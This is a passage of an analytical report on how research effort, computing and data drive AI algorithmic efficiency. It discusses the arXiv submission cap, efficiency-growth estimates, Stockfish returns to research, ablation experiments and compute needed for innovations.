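Fields usually grow as they age, which makes the effects of size and age hard to separate. In the *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans compared subjects of different sizes within the same calendar year, which removes the effect of anything that affected all of science at once. A tenfold increase in papers still raised the year-to-year correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. The pattern also held in biochemistry and molecular biology, where size and calendar year were only weakly related.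 Age alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, though Chu and Evans say they cannot rule out other causes.

AI may be less prone to this problem than most large fields. A blog post with the same title as the paper, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), accepts the general argument but makes an exception for tools that a small laboratory can easily test, such as deep learning, the method behind modern AI. A researcher who can check that a technique works has a reason to adopt it, however crowded the literature is. A field can also progress rapidly while its most famous papers stay the same, if the methods in them are good to build on. The study is better evidence against measuring progress by counting papers than against the view that research improves AI.

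It also suggests that some cuts in publication would do little harm, or even help. But Chu and Evans don't recommend simply limiting the number of papers. They argue that if careers still depended on publishing, a limit could discourage novel work in favour of safe additions to well-known ideas.

### The cap on arXiv submissions

In October 2026 arXiv, the website where researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science post papers before peer review, introduced such a limit for a different reason. Each person may now submit two papers per calendar month and have three under consideration at a time. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, announced the rule on arXiv's behalf and gave these totals:

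| Month | Submissions |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |

The first doubling took about eight years and the second took two. Submissions to the site's AI category grew more than sixfold during the second doubling, according to Avasthi (2026), a critic of the cap.

Boboris said that AI tools had removed the practical limit on how fast anyone could write papers. The cap is a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Gault (2026) reported that moderators were seeing more papers of narrow scope, more studies split into several papers, and more dense texts written by AI. A small proportion of authors was taking up much of the moderators' time.

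Submissions then rose to a record 42,152 in October, Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported. That is four per cent more than in September, but October is a day longer, and the daily average rose only about one per cent. One month is too short to show what would have happened without the cap. The cap also limits each submitter rather than the total, so it does not affect people who submit one or two papers a month, and the number of submitters can keep growing.

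An analyst who measured research effort by these figures would conclude that it had doubled in two years. Some of the increase may be real, since AI tools also speed up data analysis and programming. Avasthi argues that a researcher with such tools can get from a question to a result in days instead of months, and that the size of the scientific record now depends on the moderators' time instead of the amount of science done, because of the cap. If so, submissions overstated the growth of research before the cap, when AI made papers easy to write, and may understate it now that prolific authors have to hold papers back. Authors who reach the limit still have their staff, chips and AI systems, and can carry on with their experiments.

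## Estimates of how much progress extra research buys

Counts of papers are a poor measure of capability, so estimates of the returns to research usually compare the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. Both growth rates are uncertain, but uncertainty about efficiency growth affects the estimates more. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the rate of efficiency growth exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether AI progress could become self-sustaining, while knowing the other five inputs would together remove 24 per cent.

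### How fast algorithmic efficiency rises

The standard estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which compared 231 models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the training compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, so efficiency nearly tripled each year. The estimate covers pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text, but not post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions or reason through problems.

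Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to their data. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, sets out the equation, which in simpler notation is:

loss = floor + a ÷ (q × N)^m + b ÷ (s × D)^n

Loss measures a model's errors in predicting text, and the floor is the part of the loss that no model could remove. N is the number of adjustable numbers in the model, and D is the amount of training data. q and s describe how efficiently the methods of the time use N and D respectively, and a, b, m and n are constants. Ho and colleagues assumed that q and s grow by a fixed percentage each year, then looked for the growth rates that best matched the 231 models.

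The equation assumes that all developers have equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill argues that they do not, and that the difference can bias the result in either direction. If developers with weaker methods use more data to compensate, large datasets seem to help less than they do, and the equation credits too much of the improvement over time to better methods. If the developers with the best methods also have the most data, it credits too little. Whitfill simulated a case in which efficiency rose by 45 per cent a year. With moderate correlations between methods and data, the estimate was 93 per cent when weaker developers used more data and 16.5 per cent when stronger ones did.

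This error could make the estimated growth rate about nine times too high, in which case a threefold yearly gain would really be about 13 per cent. The estimated rate is inversely proportional to n, the exponent on data, which is about 0.37 in experiments that hold methods fixed but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. Whitfill calls this calculation a first pass, because the two exponents may differ for other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute this difference to the size of the models in their data.

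Another common method doesn't need such an equation. An analyst picks a benchmark score, then finds the first model to reach it and later models that did so with less training compute. A line through these models shows how fast the compute requirement falls, but each line is based on only a handful of models. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI gives this pair as a warning, because a fivefold gain every month would compound to more than 200 million-fold in a year. The gap probably reflects differences between the two companies more than a month of discoveries.

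*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, uses both methods. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). That paper fits trend lines to models released between 2023 and 2025 and includes gains from post-training. The median of its lines gives a 16-fold gain a year, and an average weighted by judgement gives nearly 60-fold.

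| Data and method | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Models of 2012–2023, fitted equation | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, fitted equation | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, alternative fit | 20× | 7× to 40× |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, models compared directly | 10× | 2× to 400× |
| Models of 2023–2025, MIRI's overall judgement | 20× | 2× to 200× |
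| All evidence to February 2026, Epoch AI's judgement | 10× | 2× to 50× |

The ranges are not strictly comparable. The fitted equations have 95 per cent intervals, the two judgements have 80 per cent intervals, and the range for direct comparison is the spread of individual results. The first row's range comes from a later update of the data and is wider than the one in the original paper.

Epoch AI's guess of a tenfold gain includes post-training, for which there is little public data. Anthropic has informally estimated the gain from post-training alone at threefold a year, without explaining how it reached that figure. Multiplying that by a threefold gain in pretraining would give ninefold.

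Some agreement between estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay, lists three estimates with halving times of six to eight months. One is Epoch AI's estimate for training compute, and another is a guess by Dario Amodei. The third, from Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues' *The Price of Progress* (2025), is for the cost of running models, not training them. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, but takes it from a 2024 study.

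Comparing individual models offers a rough check. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3, which came out five years earlier, and does much better on a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI estimates from this a gain of two- to fivefold a year. The compute needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. At tenfold a year, it would have fallen ten-million-fold. However, GPT-2 was a small model, and improvements that depend on scale would help less at that size.

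The evidence supports an efficiency gain of several times a year, but the share of AI progress that a limit on research could affect depends on the exact figure. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a threefold annual gain in efficiency accounts for 42 per cent of the growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale, and a tenfold gain accounts for 60 per cent.

### Catching up and advancing the frontier

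MIRI's figures describe how quickly developers catch up with an existing capability, not how quickly they advance the frontier by getting better performance than anyone has had before.

The two rates can differ widely. Suppose a company trains the world's best model with 100 units of compute, and a rival trains a near-copy on that model's outputs with three. The compute needed to reach that capability has fallen 33-fold, but nobody can yet use 100 units to train a better model than the original. Epoch AI makes this point about distillation, which reduces the compute needed to reach existing capabilities without giving access to higher ones. Followers also benefit from knowing that the capability is achievable, and often roughly how the leader achieved it.

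Catching up is easier to measure than frontier progress because it requires only release dates, scores and estimates of training compute. Measuring frontier progress requires knowing how well older methods would have performed with today's compute, but developers rarely train large models with outdated methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* comes closer to measuring this by comparing models from different years that used similar amounts of compute. It finds gains of 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on its own capability scale, with a median of about 0.4, but that range is too wide to establish the rate of frontier progress.

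If the leading developers stopped their research, others could keep catching up for some time using existing models and methods. A high catch-up rate is therefore a reason to expect capabilities to spread cheaply. It is weaker evidence about how much new capability comes from frontier research, which must be known to estimate the effect of slowing that research.

### Returns to research in computer chess

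Chess programs have much better records of both effort and progress than AI models do. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) used the records of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, whose code is public.

When someone proposes a change to Stockfish, a network of computers called Fishtest tests it. Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by the number of tests completed each day, on the advice of a major contributor to Stockfish. This measure counts people's work only to the extent that it leads to tests.

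For progress they started with Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength. A chess program also plays better on a faster computer, and Stockfish's developers have measured by how much. Erdil and colleagues used that relationship to convert each gain in rating into an equivalent gain in computing:

gain in efficiency = e^(gain in Elo ÷ 143)

A new version that plays 99 points better on the same computer therefore counts as twice as efficient. This measure is close to algorithmic efficiency in AI, but it is about the computing used to run the program instead of the computing used to train it.

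They then fitted Jones's equation to 255 measurements taken between 2013 and 2024. Progress jumped sharply in 2020, when Stockfish began using a small neural network to judge positions, so they allowed for occasional jumps as well as ordinary random variation. The best fit had a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48, which gives a return to research of 0.83. The standard error of that return is 0.15, which Tadepalli converts into a 95 per cent interval of 0.53 to 1.12.

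At the central estimate, a one per cent rise in effort eventually makes Stockfish about 0.8 per cent more efficient. The value of λ implies that halving the number of tests would at first slow progress by 24 per cent, or by between 15 and 32 per cent allowing for the error in λ. Erdil and colleagues could estimate λ and β separately because the amount of testing on Fishtest fluctuated, which they could not have done if effort had grown steadily. Both are near 0.5, the value in the earlier example in which a freeze on effort slowed progress less.

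Erdil and colleagues also tested whether effort influenced progress. If it did not, a fit as good as theirs would arise by chance about four times in 1,000. They then fitted the equation to the first 80 per cent of the data, with and without effort, and used each version to predict the rest. Including effort improved the predictions only slightly. They conclude that effort probably influenced progress, but warn that specifying the model differently could overturn the result.

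The same test failed on the whole US economy because productivity and the number of researchers both rose so steadily after 1948 that their correlation was 0.97. The 67 years of data gave about as much information for separating λ from β as three independent observations would. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity, but this reflects the limits of the data and does not show that research was useless.

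### Other kinds of software

Erdil and colleagues also studied four fields for which they had only an average rate of progress over several years. They measured effort by the number of different authors publishing in each field. A single growth rate cannot determine λ and β, so they began with a very wide range of possible values and narrowed it using the data.

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Return to research | 90 per cent interval |
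|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising images | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Learning by trial and error | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Solving logic problems | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

Linear programming is a method for solving problems such as dividing limited supplies among competing uses. In learning by trial and error, a program is more efficient if it needs fewer attempts to learn a task.

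All four central estimates are above 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the research, describes none as significantly above 1, although the interval for logic problems lies entirely above 1. Erdil and colleagues made only a rough inference of the rate of progress on logic problems. They combined the two-year doubling of Moore's law with a 2020 study's finding that better methods had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

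Author counts are also a doubtful measure of research effort, because they depend on which papers are counted as part of the field. The number of people working on a new subject grows much faster than the number in the wider discipline, so using the narrower count gives a lower estimate of the return for the same progress. Epoch AI puts more weight on chess, where the evidence is better and the estimated return is lower.

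### The ratio for AI

Researchers usually estimate the return for AI models by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort, as Cunningham and colleagues did to get a return of 1. The growth rates are logarithmic, so if efficiency and effort both triple each year, the return is ln 3 ÷ ln 3, or 1. If efficiency instead rises tenfold a year while effort still triples, the return is ln 10 ÷ ln 3, or about 2.1. The table gives the return for other combinations, including the two ends of Epoch AI's range for efficiency.

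| Yearly growth of efficiency | Effort doubles yearly | Effort triples yearly | Effort grows fivefold yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3× | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 10× | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 50× | 5.6 | 3.6 | 2.4 |

This range is wide enough to change the conclusion about self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues' threshold for it, which assumes a return of 1, is that each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index must increase research effort by 15 per cent. They estimate that the increase since February 2025 has been at most about nine per cent per point, based on a fourfold rise in productivity reported by Anthropic's staff, which they consider very likely too high. With a return of 2.1, the threshold falls to about seven per cent, so an increase of nine per cent would meet it.

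A higher return would not lengthen the delay caused by a one-off cut in research, but more progress would be lost during that delay. If the return is 2.1, halving research effort would eventually leave efficiency at less than a quarter of the level it would otherwise have reached, instead of at half.

But the return of 2.1 combines figures from different periods. Cunningham and colleagues chose a tripling of effort partly to match the older estimate of efficiency growth, while the tenfold estimate reflects more recent progress. Effort may also have grown faster recently, since OpenAI and others have begun using much more computing to run AI systems that write code. If effort now grows fivefold a year, the return is 1.4. Epoch AI adds that these calculations may count gains from larger training runs as gains from research, in which case the true return is lower.

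Tadepalli's return of 1.07 has a similar mismatch, because the staff figures mostly start in late 2022, while the efficiency rate relies mainly on the falling cost of running models between April 2024 and November 2025. Tadepalli also collects other published estimates for software, which have central values between about 0.8 and 4. One estimate for language models is 1.9, with a range of 1.1 to 3.2.

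Chess also shows that the simple ratio of growth rates can be misleading. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and testing by 23 per cent, which gives a ratio of 2.4, nearly three times the 0.83 that Erdil and colleagues found by fitting the whole record. The ratio is reliable when effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates, but effort in chess did not grow steadily. With a low λ, the ratio can be far off even when effort rises continuously. Nobody has a detailed enough record of effort in AI to make the same comparison.

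### Poorly measured effort and reverse causation

Total headcount can overstate the growth of research effort. At a company that is expanding its sales team, for example, headcount may triple while the research staff only doubles. If salaries make up a third of research spending and computing grows 3.3-fold a year, correcting this error would raise the estimated return from 0.95 to 1.07. The error matters less than the uncertainty about efficiency, though it would matter more if salaries had a larger share. Experimental compute is a greater problem, because the 3.3-fold figure is for the world's supply of AI chips, and a company may increase its experiments at a different rate.

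Averages across the industry also hide differences between laboratories. If one company has better methods than its rivals, the industry's average return is little help in predicting what would happen if that company alone cut its research.

An analyst also can't tell from the ratio whether effort caused progress or progress attracted effort. Suppose efficiency tripled every year for reasons unrelated to research spending, and companies tripled that spending every year because results were good. The ratio would still be 1, but cutting the spending would not slow progress.

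The chess estimate has a milder form of the same problem. Contributors may run more tests when a promising idea appears, which would make effort look more productive than it is. They may also run more when improvements become harder to find, which would make effort look less productive than it is. Erdil and colleagues say the bias could go either way and might overturn their finding that effort matters.

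Better evidence would come from a change in effort unrelated to the state of the program, such as a volunteer withdrawing many computers from Fishtest for personal reasons. Erdil and colleagues looked for an event or measure of this kind and found none with enough data. For AI, Whitfill suggests experiments that assign computing or methods at random, so that a developer's past success cannot determine what it gets.

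## Experiments on where efficiency gains come from and how much computing they need

Experiments can show whether a developer's good results came from its methods or its resources, which industry records cannot. Researchers train models that differ in one respect and measure how much compute each one needs. Several teams have used such tests to trace efficiency gains in language models to particular changes. The evidence conflicts on how much computing researchers need to discover those changes.

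### Removing one improvement at a time

Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency nearly tripled each year, which compounds to a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for that gain by experiment. They took a small modern language model with 3.6 million adjustable numbers, replaced one component with an older version and trained the model again. If the altered model needs 50 per cent more compute to reach the same loss, the newer component provides a 1.5-fold efficiency gain.

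| Newer component | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Rescaling values before each layer's main calculation instead of after it | 1.87× |
| A better rule for adjusting the model's numbers during training | 1.67× |
| A new way of representing word order | 1.44× |
| A new formula inside each layer | 1.17× |
| A new schedule for the size of the adjustments | under 1.05× |

Multiplying these figures together overstates the components' combined effect. Based on their separate effects, four of the changes should together have made training 3.55 times as efficient, but when Gundlach and colleagues reversed all four at once, efficiency changed by a factor of only 1.33. They suggest that components of the same generation work better together, so an old part performs worse in a new model than in the model it came from.

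All the changes they tested, including the switch from an older type of network, together gave a 7.9-fold gain. Adding other researchers' estimates for better data and two further techniques raised the total to about 76-fold, leaving a factor of about 290 unexplained.

### Two changes that help more at larger scale

The LSTM (long short-term memory), an older type of network, reads text one word at a time and carries a summary forward. Its successor, the Transformer, introduced in 2017, relates all the words in a passage to one another at once. Gundlach and colleagues trained both types at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer benefits more from extra compute. By their fitted curves, ten times the compute lowers the avoidable part of the loss by 19 per cent in a modern Transformer and by 14 per cent in an LSTM. An LSTM would need about 24 times the compute to improve as much as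 a Transformer does with ten times, so the Transformer's advantage more than doubles with every tenfold increase in scale.

The other scale-dependent improvement came in 2022, when developers corrected the balance between model size and data. They had been making models too large for the amount of training text, which reduces efficiency slightly in small runs but greatly in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from published formulas instead of training new models.

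They then extended both trends to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical training run for a leading model in their 2023 comparison:

| Source of the gain | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The total is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' figure, and it depends on a long extrapolation. The largest experiments used roughly 10^17 operations, so the 2023 figures lie about five orders of magnitude beyond anything the team trained. If the difference between the two trends were 25 per cent smaller or larger, the total would be 485-fold or 35,860-fold. LSTMs may also be able to do better than they did in these tests, because engineers spent years learning how to scale up Transformers and very few have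 published attempts to do the same for LSTMs.

The evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale is stronger within the tested range. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), which uses figures from an earlier version of the study, puts the advantage at about sixfold at 10^15 operations and 28-fold at 10^17. That it keeps growing at larger scales is an assumption. In every variant that Gundlach and colleagues tried, the same two changes accounted for most of the gain.

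### How larger training runs raise measured efficiency

Because these two gains grow with scale, some of the progress that appears to come from research comes from larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a single series of ever-larger modern models. The models' efficiency grows by 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but they have a constant twofold advantage when measured against ordinary Transformers.

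Forethought uses the earlier figures to estimate how much progress would have remained without growth in training compute. At the scales developers used, the projected efficiency gain between 2017 and 2025 is 21,400-fold, a doubling about every seven months. At a constant 10^18 operations it is only 155-fold, a doubling about every 13 months, and even that comes almost entirely from one change, the switch to the Transformer.

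On a logarithmic scale, then, about half of the measured efficiency gain needed larger training runs. The earlier estimate, based on a threefold yearly gain, was that efficiency accounts for 42 per cent of the growth in effective compute. If the same share of the gain needs larger runs today, only 21 per cent of that growth would come from new methods whose benefit does not depend on scale, and holding training compute constant would remove the other 79 per cent.

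Research still matters in this account, because larger training runs would have improved AI much less without the Transformer. But the benefit of a discovery arrives over many years. If research were cut today, developers would still have methods that keep improving as they add chips. They would mainly lose future discoveries, whose value would also have grown over time. Progress might therefore slow only a little at first and much more later.

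It may also be hard to prevent such discoveries while training runs keep growing. Forethought points out that at today's scale, even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM by a margin researchers could hardly miss. More compute makes a good idea easier to recognise, so less skilled researchers can find it.

The share that depends on scale could be larger than Gundlach and colleagues estimate. They credit a constant twofold gain to the "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the model for each word. Forethought cites two studies in which this gain grows with scale, to sevenfold at 10^22 operations in one and 20-fold at 10^20 in the other. No comparable measurement exists for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its successes. Forethought thinks the gains from reinforcement learning probably depend on scale too, since a model that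 almost never succeeds has little to learn from. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, so this is a large gap in the evidence.

### Gains in small models

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues looked for improvements that do not need large scale. They trained versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, adding one method at a time. In the table, a figure below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

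| Method | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation (keeps values inside the network in a steady range) | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary embeddings (represent word order) | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention (makes better use of a chip's memory) | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| These three together | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory) | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention (compares fewer pairs of words) | 0.52× | 0.96× |

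FlashAttention cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320 without reducing the number of operations. Counting operations therefore misses some useful research.

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that hardware restrictions cannot stop all progress, because the first three methods work even in small models. That seems right, but the combined gain fell by nearly half when the model roughly doubled in size, so some gains that look independent of scale may shrink in the models that matter most to policymakers. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, however, and every run stopped after 50,000 steps, well short of full training.

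The last two rows show a problem for researchers with few chips. Sparse attention made the smaller model half as efficient but barely affected the larger one, so a laboratory that could run only the smaller test would probably have rejected it. Neither method improved training efficiency at the sizes tested, and their reputation comes from their use in much larger models.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), one team member's account of the same research, estimates that scale-dependent improvements produced perhaps 99 per cent of the cumulative gain. This figure is not directly comparable with Gundlach and colleagues' 88 per cent, which uses logarithms. Both accounts rank the Transformer far above every other improvement.

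### Better data

Neither set of experiments varied the training data. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that data explains much of what analysts attribute to algorithms. Qwen3, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has almost the same design as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on ordinary web pages, while Alibaba also trained Qwen3 on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, much of it chosen to resemble the benchmarks.

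Some of this progress is narrow. Millidge writes that Llama 2 probably contains more information about obscure forum posts from 2008, but that nobody tests for that. Millidge argues from experience in the field and offers no measurements, but does propose checking the argument by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute.

Patel and Han ran a version of that experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They chose one public model design and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on the combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations, better data had reduced the compute needed 12-fold and better designs 3.7-fold.

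Those two gains do not multiply either. Moving from the 2019 design and data to those of 2025 raised efficiency about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12 and 3.7 would give 44-fold. The yearly rate is about half of Ho and colleagues' estimate. Patel and Han attribute the difference partly to the small size of their models, which would hide gains that depend on scale.

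Data looks less important in the work of Gundlach and colleagues, who allow it only a threefold gain. The two results are compatible because they are based on different measures. Gundlach and colleagues track how well a model predicts general web text, and a dataset full of worked mathematics problems may improve those predictions little while greatly improving benchmark scores.

The split of efficiency gains between better data and better design would probably be different at the frontier. Small models have little capacity, so careful data selection helps them a lot, while a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. Better designs help large models more, according to Patel and Han, because many of them keep large training runs from failing or running out of memory. Tests on small models don't measure this benefit.

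Selection also has a limit. Most of the datasets in the experiment are subsets of the same web crawl, and developers cannot keep improving a fixed collection forever. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, which might overcome the limit.

Human researchers look easier to replace because data is so important. Much of the work on data is training models on different selections of text and comparing their scores. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Patel and Han quote, thinks automated researchers could do this well. A rule that cut human staff might therefore slow progress in data less than it slowed the search for new designs, if companies kept the chips they need for the tests.

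### How much computing new ideas have taken

A company that loses computing for experiments can still think of new methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much computing it took to develop 36 innovations used in the initial training of two leading open models, Llama 3, from Meta, and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations in the experiments reported in the original paper and estimated the speed of the hardware.

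The amount of computing needed varies enormously. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations on eight long-obsolete chips. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations, because they carry out the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers can check them without training a full model. Some of these nine still need many chips. ZeRO, which divides a model's training across machines, took hardware with the combined speed of about 50 Nvidia H100 chips.

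Barnett then found that either of two strict limits would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. One capped total operations at the amount used to train GPT-2, and the other capped hardware at eight H100s, a single standard server. The original Transformer experiments used about one per cent of the computing speed that the hardware cap would have allowed. The most valuable improvement of the period therefore took relatively little computing to find, though exploiting it fully took very large training runs.

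*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the rebalancing of model size and data took years to discover partly because finding the mistake in the earlier balance required a series of very large training runs. A count that treats all 36 innovations as equal cannot show how much of the progress a cap on computing would have blocked.

The most serious limitation, which Barnett acknowledges, is that the catalogue leaves out failed experiments. If nine ideas fail for every one that works, and each takes the same amount of computing, a success takes ten times the published figure. A team with a fixed amount of computing each month would then find successes a tenth as often as the catalogue implies. The effect is hard to judge because researchers with less computing would stop unpromising experiments earlier. The published figures are a lower bound on the computing researchers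 used, though they may have needed less.

Other omissions make ideas look as if they needed less computing than they did. Barnett counts only the paper that introduced an innovation, not the earlier work behind it or the later tests at larger scale. The catalogue includes closed laboratories, which often run the largest experiments, only if they published. The study also leaves out post-training, where research may need less computing or, as companies spend more on reinforcement learning, considerably more.

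For innovations that took a significant amount of computing, the number of operations grew 2.53-fold a year (95 per cent interval 1.86 to 3.38), or about 100-fold in five years. Barnett projects that the typical innovation will involve about 1,000 H100s by 2028, and that caps near that level might slow research. But researchers may have used more chips only because they had more. The world's supply of AI chips has grown 3.3-fold a year, which is within the interval for the growth in operations.

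### Evidence that computing limits research

Companies spend as if experiments were very valuable. Epoch AI estimates that 90 per cent of OpenAI's 2024 research computing, costing about $4.5 billion, went to work other than final training runs, such as tests at different scales, synthetic data and basic research. This split is approximate because Epoch AI inferred it from press reports of OpenAI's total costs and its own estimates of what the released models cost to train.

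The following year, OpenAI's projected spending on research computing nearly doubled, to about $9 billion. Yet GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, so looking only at final runs would have wrongly suggested that OpenAI was using less computing overall.

OpenAI's large budgets show that it expected experiments to be worth their cost, but not how much slower its research would have been with half as many experiments. That depends on how easily people can make up for having fewer chips. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

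Their method uses changes in relative prices. Researchers' wages rose while computing became cheaper, so companies had a reason to use more chips per person. The ratio of chips to people changed by about 2.6 per cent for every one per cent change in relative prices, an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.6. That would make people and computing good substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then measured computing by how many experiments near the size of a leading model it could run. Leading models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive, even though chips became cheaper. On this measure σ was −0.1, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which implies that extra people could not replace missing experiments at all.

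The value of σ matters most when the cut is deep, as it does with cuts in staff. If computing makes up two thirds of research costs, halving experimental compute reduces research effort by 35 per cent when σ is 2.6 and by 50 per cent when σ is 0. Cutting experimental compute by 90 per cent reduces effort by 68 per cent when σ is 2.6 and by 90 per cent when σ is 0.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no record of research compute at most of the companies, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. Epoch AI's figures imply that OpenAI's research compute in 2024 was nine times what its final training runs used. The error would matter little if the true ratio were constant, but nobody knows whether it was. The assumption also means that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changes in the data, and Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make their second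 estimate badly wrong. Calculating computing prices differently lowers the first estimate from 2.6 to 0.9, and at 0.9 people are no longer good substitutes for chips.

Their second measure divides research computing by the size of a leading training run, so a computing shortage that shrank both equally would leave the number of frontier-sized experiments unchanged. Only a cut aimed at experiments would reduce that number. The general shortage would still slow progress, because the leading models would be smaller.

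Whitfill and colleagues forecast that halving the growth of computing would slow the growth of METR's time horizon by 45 to 50 per cent. The forecast is based on the assumptions that the time horizon rises steadily with effective compute and that research depends on experimental compute.

The team tested only the first. They compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because the models in each family share nearly the same methods and data. The time horizon rose fairly steadily with training compute over about four orders of magnitude, with some levelling off at the top. If the levelling off is real, slower growth in computing would delay a one-week time horizon by seven years relative to the past trend, instead of two.

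The forecast does not test how heavily research depends on experimental compute. Even the version that includes staff assumes a fixed contribution from compute, so the forecast shows only what would follow if research depended on compute as much as the model assumes.

### Why the evidence conflicts

Barnett's catalogue suggests that many good ideas need little computing, while OpenAI's budget suggests that research needs a great deal. Much of the conflict arises because the two cover different work. The catalogue records the computing needed to demonstrate a method that worked. The budget also covers methods that failed, checking that a promising method still works in a large model, combining it with dozens of others, and producing data.

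These further steps cannot always wait until the final run. When a training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars, a company has good reason to catch errors by testing at increasing sizes first. Gundlach and colleagues add that some valuable methods might look harmful at small scale, so a laboratory with few chips would never find them.

Researchers disagree about how large the experiments have to be. Tom Davidson, a co-author of the study of self-sustaining acceleration discussed earlier, argues that researchers can extrapolate from small ones. He notes that algorithmic progress has not slowed, even though the world can now do fewer frontier-sized runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. If so, a cap of eight H100s would rule out experiments that the companies consider small, while a cap of several thousand might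 hardly affect them.

Barnett's sample and OpenAI's budget both come from years when leading laboratories had plenty of chips. Nobody in either record was trying to make as much progress as possible with very little computing. Barnett expects researchers under a tight limit to run smaller experiments and look for methods that suit smaller models. That shift would soften the effect of a cap, but the methods it produced might be less useful at the frontier. Chinese laboratories under US export controls offer a partial test of Barnett's expectation, which a later section examines.

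The forecast also includes the effect of slower growth in training compute, which does not depend on research. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, with their return to research of 0.95, the time horizon's growth would slow by about 26 per cent if training compute grew half as fast and efficiency kept rising at its old rate. The rest of the 50 per cent slowdown depends on how much computing researchers need for experiments, and Barnett's results cast doubt only on that part.

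## Surveys of researchers, and tests of AI systems as researchers

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) is the largest collection of AI researchers' opinions on whether progress depends more on researchers or on computing. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, emailed people who had published at leading AI venues in 2022. It received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15 per cent, and each respondent saw only some of the questions.

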